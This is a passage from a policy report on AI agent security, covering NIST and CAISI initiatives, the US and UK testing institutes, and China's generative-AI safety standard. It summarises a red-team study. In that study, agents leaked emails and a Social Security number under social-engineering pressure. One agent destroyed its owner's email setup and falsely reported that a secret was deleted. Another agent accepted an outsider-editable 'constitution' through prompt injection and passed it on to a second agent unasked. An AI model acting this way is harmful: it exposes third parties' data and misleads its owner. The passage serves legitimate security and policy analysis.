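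Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents. The resulting paper describes eleven cases in detail, and many of the attacks required no technical skill. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 emails from someone else's agent, followed by the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when asked to forward the whole message.

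In another case, someone other than the owner emailed an agent a secret and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it eventually wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. But the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

In the clearest example of prompt injection, an outsider persuaded an agent to keep a "constitution", a document of rules, in its memory. The outsider could later edit the document remotely to change the agent's instructions. The agent also shared the link to the document with a second agent without being asked, which extended the outsider's influence to that agent.

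The agents resisted some attacks. One refused repeated requests to alter stored emails. Two others received an email from someone impersonating their owner and claiming that the owner's Discord account had been stolen. They correctly rejected the email, but they checked its claim by asking that same Discord account, and a thief would have given them the same answer.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how often. They also let the agents use tools without restrictions, which a careful company would not do. Tighter permissions would have prevented some of the damage, but the agents would still have had no dependable way to tell whether an instruction came from their designated owner or from a stranger who sounded confident.

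Shapira and colleagues want policymakers to give urgent attention to responsibility. When an agent destroys its owner's email setup at a stranger's request, the fault could lie with the stranger, the owner, the framework's developers or the company that trained the model. They leave that question open. Their more concrete request is that builders and deployers explain what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures remain. They also offer their cases as evidence for NIST's work on agent identity and authorization, though they doubt whether current agents can support such standards.

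### Where the findings go

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually reports it privately to the vendor, which fixes it before the details become public. The flaw then gets a number in a catalogue called CVE, so anyone using the product can check whether they have the fix. Prompt injection doesn't fit this routine well. The vendor may have no complete fix, the attack may work only some of the time, and the same text may also work on a competitor's model.

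Gray Swan's competition deals with part of this problem. He and Zharmagambetov report that each developer receives the attack data for its own models, while the UK and US institutes receive everything. According to NIST, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too. The developer of a weak model therefore has most to learn from attacks on its competitors' models, but it does not receive that data. The two institutes could warn such developers, but CAISI has said only that it will use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own measurements.

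Anyone coordinating such warnings would need reports in a common format. For another laboratory to reproduce a hijacking, a report would have to include the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. It would also need enough detail to show whether the model, the surrounding software or the owner's settings were at fault. In their comments to NIST, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE.

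Researchers also need permission to look for flaws. Participants in Gray Swan's competition presumably have it, because the developers are partners. Gray Swan is also running a three-week "bug bounty", which offers prizes for successful prompt injections against deployed agent software. Reflection, the AI company that developed Beam, is sponsoring it with other developers. Someone who finds a flaw outside these events may still risk a lawsuit or a closed account, unless the developer has made the kind of promise that the 2024 safe-harbour proposal called for. A bounty cannot fully replace that promise, because its sponsors decide which products and attacks it covers.

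OWASP, a nonprofit community of software security specialists, catalogs types of flaws rather than individual flaws. Prompt injection is first on its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Shapira and colleagues matched five of the ten risks to failures in their study: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, leaks of the agent's hidden instructions, uncontrolled use of computing resources, and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more power than it needs. Several comments to NIST cited OWASP's lists, including a separate one for agents.

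A list like this is useful because it gives developers, buyers and auditors the same names for the same problems, and a volunteer community can revise it without waiting for a legislature. But it doesn't provide a test, so two auditors could agree that excessive agency is dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular agent has too much of it.

### What NIST has published

CAISI published its request for information on agent security on January 8, 2026, and launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars. The first is to help industry develop standards and to support American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is to encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents and other software communicate. The third is to advance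 research on agent security and identity. The announcement presents security largely as a way to increase adoption, and lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among the aims.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cited the 2025 hijacking evaluation as evidence of the risk. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, not ordinary chatbots. NIST asked which threats are unique to agents, how well defences work, how to assess a particular agent, and how to restrict, monitor or undo its actions. The legal authority NIST cited covers measurement research, best practices and help for industry, so nothing in the request suggested that binding rules would follow.

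More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

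A separate concept paper from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, open for comment until April 2, dealt with identity (how other systems can tell which agent is acting and for whom) and authorization (what that agent may do). Okta, which sells identity software, told NIST that agents should have their own digital identities, and others wanted credentials that a system could cancel within moments. Such credentials could have prevented some of the impersonation in Shapira and colleagues' study. They would not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent would still have valid credentials, but they could limit its access and help investigators trace what it did.

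NIST's laboratory has continued this work in a series of blog posts. The first, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), appeared in August, and Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

The listening sessions, planned to start in April, were about obstacles to adopting AI in particular sectors. GovCIO Media describes a related CAISI project covering healthcare, finance and education, and quotes a NIST official who expects papers and guidelines from such work. NIST could learn a good deal from these sessions about why a hospital hesitates to use an agent, but it is less likely to hear from people harmed by someone else's agent.

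On October 16, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), published ten practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" here means AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the guidance the most detailed the federal government had issued on securing the closed environments in which developers test models, and stressed that it is voluntary.

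On November 9, NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) by Hamin and four co-authors, including one from the UK AI Security Institute. The draft classifies attacks on AI systems and defines terms for them so that later standards can share a vocabulary. NIST's bulletin on the draft describes a new index of attacks on agents. The public can comment until December 18.

### Whether any of it is testable

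None of these documents appears to contain a requirement that an independent laboratory could use to pass or fail an agent. The request for information consists of questions, the summary reports the answers, and the draft taxonomy provides definitions. NIST distinguishes standards from the voluntary guidelines it regularly produces. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (NIST, 2026) defines a standard as a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Although the Initiative's name refers to standards, NIST's publications on agents so far are preparation for them. ETSI has already published a security standard for AI.

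The *Key Practices* tell organisations to limit an agent's network access, using a strict list of permitted connections "where possible", and to send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. An inspector could check whether the list and the gateway exist. But the organisation decides where a strict list is possible, and no practice sets a maximum acceptable rate of successful attacks.

The document also largely sets prompt injection aside. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. According to a footnote, an agent that obeys planted text is following the attacker's instructions, so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense in guidance about agents that exceed their limits on their own, but it means the most specific federal practices for agents focus on a different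 problem from the one CAISI has measured since 2025.

NIST could write a more precise standard, such as one requiring an agent's software to block any payment the user has not approved, using a check that the model cannot alter. A laboratory could test this by replacing the model with a simple program that always attempts an unapproved payment, and seeing whether the check blocks it. The test would not go out of date as AgentDojo's original attacks did, because the laboratory would not need to invent new attacks.

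This approach works only for actions that someone can list in advance. No simple rule can determine whether a particular email contains something its owner would want to keep private. For such cases a standard would still need skilled people to attack the agent, and rules on how long they work, what they know about the agent and how many of their attacks may succeed. It would also have to allow for some variation between teams.

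### Should the guidance stay voluntary?

Most of the industry wants NIST to write guidance on agents. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations asked it to add this material to its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. The trade associations generally urged NIST to keep the guidance voluntary and not to prescribe particular methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that rules written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. TechNet, in comments quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, favoured a "collaborative, iterative approach" based on practical guidance and real-world testing.

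The evidence on attacks partly supports this position. A law that specified the AgentDojo attacks of 2024 would have been obsolete within months, and the people who know most about new attacks work mainly for developers, security companies and the two government institutes. Voluntary guidance can also gain force later. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early in developing the standards because they could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

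Critics of the Initiative complain that it has mainly produced more consultation. NIST took about two years to complete its AI Risk Management Framework, and agents have spread quickly while it gathers comments. A developer can ignore everything NIST has published on agents without breaking any rule. Some supporters of rapid adoption also want the government to do more. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) argues that legitimate security concerns are slowing the use of agents, and that the government could speed it up by promoting strong standards.

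Customers are unlikely to solve the problem by choosing safer products. A successful attack can leave no trace in the agent's reply, so the agent's owner may never learn about it. Much of the harm also falls on people who did not choose the agent, such as those whose messages appeared in the leaked list of 124. A company has less reason to pay for protection when neither its customers nor the victims can tell that its product was at fault.

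Voluntary guidance therefore suits some measures much better than others. Attack methods change too quickly to be written into law, and NIST is right to keep revising its tests with outside researchers. Basic controls change slowly. Commenters' most frequent recommendations included limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and isolating it from other systems, and many also wanted a person to approve consequential actions. Requiring these controls would place relatively little burden on responsible companies, because they would mostly be following their own advice. NIST has the expertise to write testable requirements, but a legislature, a regulator or a large buyer such as the General Services Administration would have to make them binding.

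## Government testing institutes in the US and UK: mandate, money and independence

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, which both worked on the hijacking tests, cannot order a company to fix the problems they find. They get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Both governments set up their institutes without passing a law, so later governments can easily rename, redirect or close them. The Trump administration has already renamed the American one twice.

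### The two institutes side by side

Britain and the US announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a taskforce set up that spring with £100 million. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government said from the start that it would not be a regulator. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, focused it more on crime and national security, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work.

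The American institute is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published in November, puts the institute's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

| | US: CAISI, now CAISSI | UK: AI Security Institute |
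|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | Government decision, no statute (2023) |
| Reporting line | Head of NIST, as acting director; informally, a White House office (November 2026) | Ministers in its parent department (2023) |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Roughly $80 million (November 2026) |
| Staff | No permanent director (November 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) |
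| Unreleased models | Voluntary agreements (since August 2024) | Voluntary cooperation (since 2023) |
| Results on named models | Publication had stopped by August 2026 | Publishes some results (2025) |

Congress set a maximum for NIST's 2026 spending through CAISI but no minimum. According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in its 2026 agreement and directed the agency to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million on work through CAISI. That maximum is about 0.5% of NIST's money.

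If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. The British budget would pay for about 266 on the same assumption. A team of 33 can test a few models well, but it would struggle to cover every major release while also writing guidance, answering Congress and attending standards committees.

Both institutes depend on developers for early access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute study major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they went on sale. A developer could stop cooperating without breaking the law. Neither institute can demand access to a model, delay its release, order a fix or impose a fine, though both can test any product that customers can buy.

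### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. The institute published the hijacking evaluation three days before President Trump took office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute survived.

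In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented it as industry's main point of contact in the government. It kept its voluntary agreements and its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess foreign models, resist foreign rules that burden American companies, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

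After the institutes were renamed, CAISI's staff continued to measure how easily attackers can hijack agents and to work with their British colleagues. The centre's role changed more, because it is now meant to help the companies whose models it tests. An institute can test models impartially while acting as industry's contact point, but it is in an awkward position when a company's model does badly.

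### The White House and the missing results

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The same report said that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

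Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources are anonymous, but they include former officials, a current White House official and a senior Commerce official, and their accounts are consistent enough to make the general picture credible.

Neither report shows that anyone in the White House has changed a finding. Critics told the Associated Press they worry that results on cybersecurity or bioweapons could be altered or muted to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is plausible because it has so little of either.

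In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The centre still publishes other work. In October it issued the ten practices for agent incidents with two security agencies, and in November NIST released the draft taxonomy of attacks. But the results on named models, which it no longer publishes, are the most likely to embarrass a company, and they are more useful than a taxonomy to a buyer choosing between products.

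The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it cited the president's new Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the voluntary accord with AI companies, and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. It also promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people". The statement did not explain why the results stopped or who now decides whether to release them.

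An institute without legal powers has influence only if people believe what it publishes. The White House wants American companies to succeed, and in September it signed an accord with several of them, so it has an interest in reassuring test results. Even if nobody interferes, outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished evaluation found nothing or something inconvenient. British law has not solved this problem either. Britain's institute answers to a department that also promotes the technology industry, and ministers could tell it to stop publishing. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the institute an arm's-length body and give the companies' voluntary commitments legal force. No legislation had followed by the end of 2025.

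### What Congress has offered

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the American centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science, Space and Technology Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though the administration has since given it a different name.

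Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, arguing that the bill gave the centre too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, and the removal of a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill. A budget of $20 million would be double the centre's current maximum but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget, while $100 million would exceed the British figure.

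The same day, the committee approved a related bill that would require NIST to run a voluntary programme for tracking AI vulnerabilities and flaws. Commenters on agent security had asked NIST for a similar programme, modelled on the CVE catalogue. If both bills passed, the centre's testers would have a public place to record the weaknesses they find, but the programme could not require developers to contribute theirs.

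After committee approval, the full House and the Senate must still pass the bill. If they do not do so before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An authorisation provides no money by itself, because Congress appropriates funds in separate laws.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a much more contentious discussion draft from early June, also includes the centre, in its opening title on the governance of advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the draft would combine a permanent centre with safety provisions for the most capable models and would override many state AI laws. Members who readily voted for a testing centre may not accept it if the same bill overrides laws like California's.

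Funding for 2027 is unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a draft bill dated November 12, prepared for senators to amend and vote on. In the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee recommends $81.06 billion across two departments and several science agencies, and lists AI among the fields in which research at NIST and elsewhere should "enhance American competitiveness".

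Irene Ngun's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, finds that the Senate would keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels, although the president had sought deep cuts. The two chambers have not yet agreed, and stopgap funding runs out on December 11. The Senate drafts also contain new reporting requirements, partly because members of Congress worry that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money. That concern is quite relevant to a centre whose last appropriation set a maximum but no minimum.

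### Where a British finding went

The British institute's research appears to reach people who write requirements. Its testers helped devise the new attacks in the January 2025 hijacking evaluation, and NIST cited the results in its request for comments on agent security. A researcher from the institute also co-wrote NIST's draft taxonomy.

The finding reached a foreign standards agency and helped to put a question on its agenda. Twenty-two months after publication, the finding had still not become a requirement. The British testers did their part reasonably well, but nobody was responsible for turning their result into a pass mark.

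The British government's 2023 white paper on AI left regulation to existing authorities, each within its own field. If a hijacked agent leaked a customer's emails, the case would probably go to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. If the agent belonged to a bank and sent money to a thief, the Financial Conduct Authority would have an interest. The same weakness in one model could cause both failures, but the white paper made no authority responsible for the model itself and required none to respond to the institute's results.

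The British government has had more success with ETSI's AI security standard, which grew out of a code of practice that the institute's parent department wrote with the National Cyber Security Centre. Officials started with a text meant to become a standard and a standards body willing to take it, whereas the hijacking evaluation started as research and had neither.

### Three routes into international standards

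*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were unusually well placed to help write such standards, because they combine technical staff with government authority and can bring together companies, academics and others in their own countries. It proposed three groupings of countries and judged them mainly on responsiveness (whether they could write and revise standards fast enough), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interests would take part) and expertise.

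The most ambitious proposal was for the institutes to write standards themselves. The members would be the European Union and the ten countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, working through an international network of institutes. The paper rated this group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, because it consists mainly of rich countries. It described the group as best suited to matters like-minded governments could agree on, such as safety thresholds, and suggested that members could later submit their texts to ISO and IEC. Most institutes would have needed a wider mandate and more staff, and the paper singled out the British one.

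The paper assigned thresholds, the part of a standard that most needs legitimacy, to the group with the least legitimacy. A possible defence, that these countries have similar values and a similar appetite for risk, is harder to believe now than in 2024. The network first met in November of that year and its members have run joint tests, but the American institute has since acquired a mandate to resist foreign regulation. In December 2025 the network adopted a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science but not "safety". The American and British institutes have produced shared attacks, shared competition data and a draft vocabulary, all useful for writing a standard, but they have not agreed on how often a model may fail.

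A US–China grouping, with or without the Seoul signatories, was meant to build trust between the two leading AI powers. The paper rated it medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise, and proposed that it start with procedures such as incident response plans. It predicted that the main obstacle would be American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies. In February 2025, several Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which gave China a closer counterpart to the institutes. But CAISI has mostly dealt with Chinese AI by testing it as a rival's product. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The administration used this result to warn against Chinese models,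 although such a result could also start a technical conversation about a shared weakness.

The paper's remaining option was to work through the existing ISO/IEC committee on AI. Each country has one representative body there, so an institute would advise that body and perhaps supply an expert to a working group. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating and 26 observing members, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, and had published 31 standards with another 35 in progress. The paper rated it high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, which is too slow for a test built on known attacks.

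This route is the closest to current American policy, because the AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to strengthen American leadership in international bodies. But the paper's reason for involving institutes was that national standards organisations lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on companies for it. The companies may therefore capture the process, and an institute could give expert advice on the public's behalf. An institute instructed to secure American dominance of international standards is a doubtful check on American companies. The British institute might be a more convincing one if its government gave it the task.

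### Should a testing institute have legal powers?

Many people who design testing institutes want to keep testing separate from enforcement, because companies will disclose more to a body that cannot punish them. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names. NASA collects the reports because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences, to do it. The Gray Swan competition suggests that AI developers behave similarly. They took part even though both institutes received all the attack data, but they would probably have hesitated if either institute could have fined them for the results.

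OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. This is some evidence that a large developer finds a tester without regulatory powers useful, and perhaps also that the company would prefer such a tester to a regulator.

The objection to relying on companies' goodwill is that, although a company with a strong model gains from an early government test, one that suspects a serious flaw shortly before a profitable launch has a strong incentive to offer less time or an older version. An institute that needs companies to invite it back may also soften its reports. The September accord has a similar weakness. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

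The same article compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a single agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, without having to rely on manufacturers for crash data. The agency can buy cars from dealers, and AI institutes can likewise test a released model without the developer's cooperation. But they need cooperation, or a legal right, to examine a model before release, test a version with its safeguards removed, or look at its internal workings.

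One body can have the power to demand information while another has the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the US, can subpoena records and witnesses but cannot fine an airline or write a rule. The Transportation Department must formally answer the board's safety recommendations within 90 days, and people suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence. An AI institute set up this way would have a right to test the most capable systems before release, and a named regulator would have to answer its findings in public. That seems better than relying on goodwill alone or having a single agency do everything. However, a law that compels a company to hand over a model can't easily compel its engineers to say where they think the model is weak, so some confidential, voluntary channel would still be worth keeping.

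The US would also have to decide which regulator responds. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles for AI regulation that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October. A federal testing role would be much stronger if Congress gave the tester a right of access.

Access alone would not have prevented the trouble of 2026, when the American centre had enough access to evaluate models but the results stopped appearing. A law establishing the centre would therefore need to set a deadline for publishing each evaluation, allow redactions for genuine security reasons, and name the official who must justify them to Congress.

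## China's national standard for generative AI services

A company in China needs the internet regulator's acceptance before it offers a chatbot to the public, and a government standards committee has set numerical requirements for the model. At least 90% of its answers to test questions must be free of 31 listed risks. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The American and British testing institutes have no comparable pass marks and cannot keep a product off the market. But the Chinese requirements also cover political speech, and the first risk on the list is incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

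### Who writes the standard and who uses it

TC260 is the committee that writes national cybersecurity standards under the Standardization Administration of China. In July 2023 the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI. The Measures require a security assessment and an official filing for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people, but contain little detail on what to assess.

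TC260 wrote the detailed requirements. It released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) that October and published the final technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003 on February 29, less than eight months after the Measures. The committee then developed it into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

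"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a company can legally ignore it, but the filing makes that very difficult in practice. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that an application must include the company's test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. The standard describes how to prepare all three. The CAC also runs its own tests, so following the standard is necessary but not sufficient.

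Forty-one organisations drafted the national standard, and 23 of them are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. None of the 41 is a foreign developer. The first two organisations listed are the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. The drafters also include eight universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

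The drafters cite no research, only four other Chinese standards and guides and the Interim Measures, so a reader cannot find out why the pass mark is 90% rather than 80% or 99%. Some research came later, such as *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), which took its categories from the TC260 document and used them to test ten Chinese models.

### From technical document to national standard

The 2024 document TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The national standard omits this passage. It also drops a rule that a service built on another company's model must use a model filed with the regulator, which some readers had interpreted as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3. TC260-003 required companies to act against a user, for instance by suspending the service, after three improper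 inputs in a row or five in a day. The national standard lets companies set these limits themselves.

The 2025 text adds rules for models that run on phones and other devices, regular checks for hidden backdoors, and a method for assessing each requirement. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the refusal limits and the sizes of the question banks now appear only in an appendix "for reference". This makes them formally weaker, although assessors following the appendix would still mark a model non-compliant if it missed the refusal limits.

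### The numbers

The checks begin with training data. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

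The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them at least monthly. Human graders assess the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, and software assesses its answers to another random selection of at least 1,000. The model must score at least 90% in both assessments.

A refusal contains none of the listed risks, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The separate refusal tests keep such a model from passing. The company writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and tests the model on at least 300 from each set.

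The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before filtering. This makes a tolerance of one bad answer in ten less alarming than it looks, but the standard sets no pass mark for the filtered output that users see.

### One invented model takes the test

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on the smallest permitted samples. Human graders find a listed risk in 62 of 1,000 answers, for a score of 93.8%, and software finds one in 71, for a score of 92.9%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), three more than required. But it fails because it also refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), and the limit is 15.

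The company has to get the chatbot to answer three more of those questions. If it does this by making the chatbot generally less cautious, it can lose at most three correct refusals.

Luck also affects the result, because the standard compares the sample directly with the threshold and has no confidence requirement like the 95% in the invented dosage standard. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 6% of all such questions, it would still pass about 28% of the time on a fresh random set of 300, and the standard doesn't limit retakes.

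The 90% threshold also applies to an average across very different risks. The standard requires only 20 questions about harm to someone's physical or mental health in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers to all ten, including any about overdoses or suicide, would lose only one percentage point and could still pass.

### Political content and everything else

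The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups and tests some much harder than others.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum blocked keywords per risk | Part of the required refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | None set | No |
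| Violations of other people's rights, including health and privacy | 7 | 20 | None set | No |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | None set | No |

The "socialist core values" group mixes censorship with rules that many democracies would accept. It covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. With the minimum number of questions for each risk, the group makes up a fifth of a 2,000-question bank, so a chatbot that failed every question in the group would score about 80% at most and could not pass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft companion standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translation notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist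 Party rule.

The standard requires that the questions a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot simply refuse to discuss politics. Companies seem to have responded by preparing answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots, found that their replies on human rights and the political system were almost identical however the testers phrased the question.

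The privacy rules mostly govern what companies do. A company needs people's consent before it trains on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. Users must be able to stop the company from training on what they type, and reaching that setting should take no more than four clicks. For medical advice and psychological counselling, the standard calls only for protection "appropriate to the level of risk". It requires companies to monitor for injection attacks but sets no maximum success rate for them.

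### How strictly the CAC applies it

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing is a formality or a licence. For public chatbots, at least, it is effectively a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found two procedures. The older one, for registering algorithms, was fairly easy. Companies with public chatbots also had to give provincial officials test accounts before launch, and sometimes had to retrain the model several times until the CAC was satisfied. No company formally fails, because it can always adjust the model and try again, and the CAC publishes only the successes.

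Officials often demanded more than the standard does. Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has an interest in making compliance sound hard, and one of its companies helped draft the national standard. But the Wall Street Journal reported even larger numbers in July 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Its sources described banks of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must decline, about half of them political. An employee in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a special CAC team had carried out its audit in the company's conference room, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

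Enforcement seems much weaker for training data. The CAC can question a chatbot through a test account, but it has no equally easy way to check what data the model was trained on. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright are hard to enforce, and a Beijing tech worker argued that companies could conceal data that broke the rules.

The process has become faster since those interviews. Beijing's authorities reported in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The national total rose from 302 services at the end of 2024 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by October 31, 2026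 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model. Each application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

Foreign companies file too. Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

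The CAC also acts against products already on the market. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. Products can break Chinese rules in many ways, so this figure doesn't show how many had skipped the filing.

### How models perform

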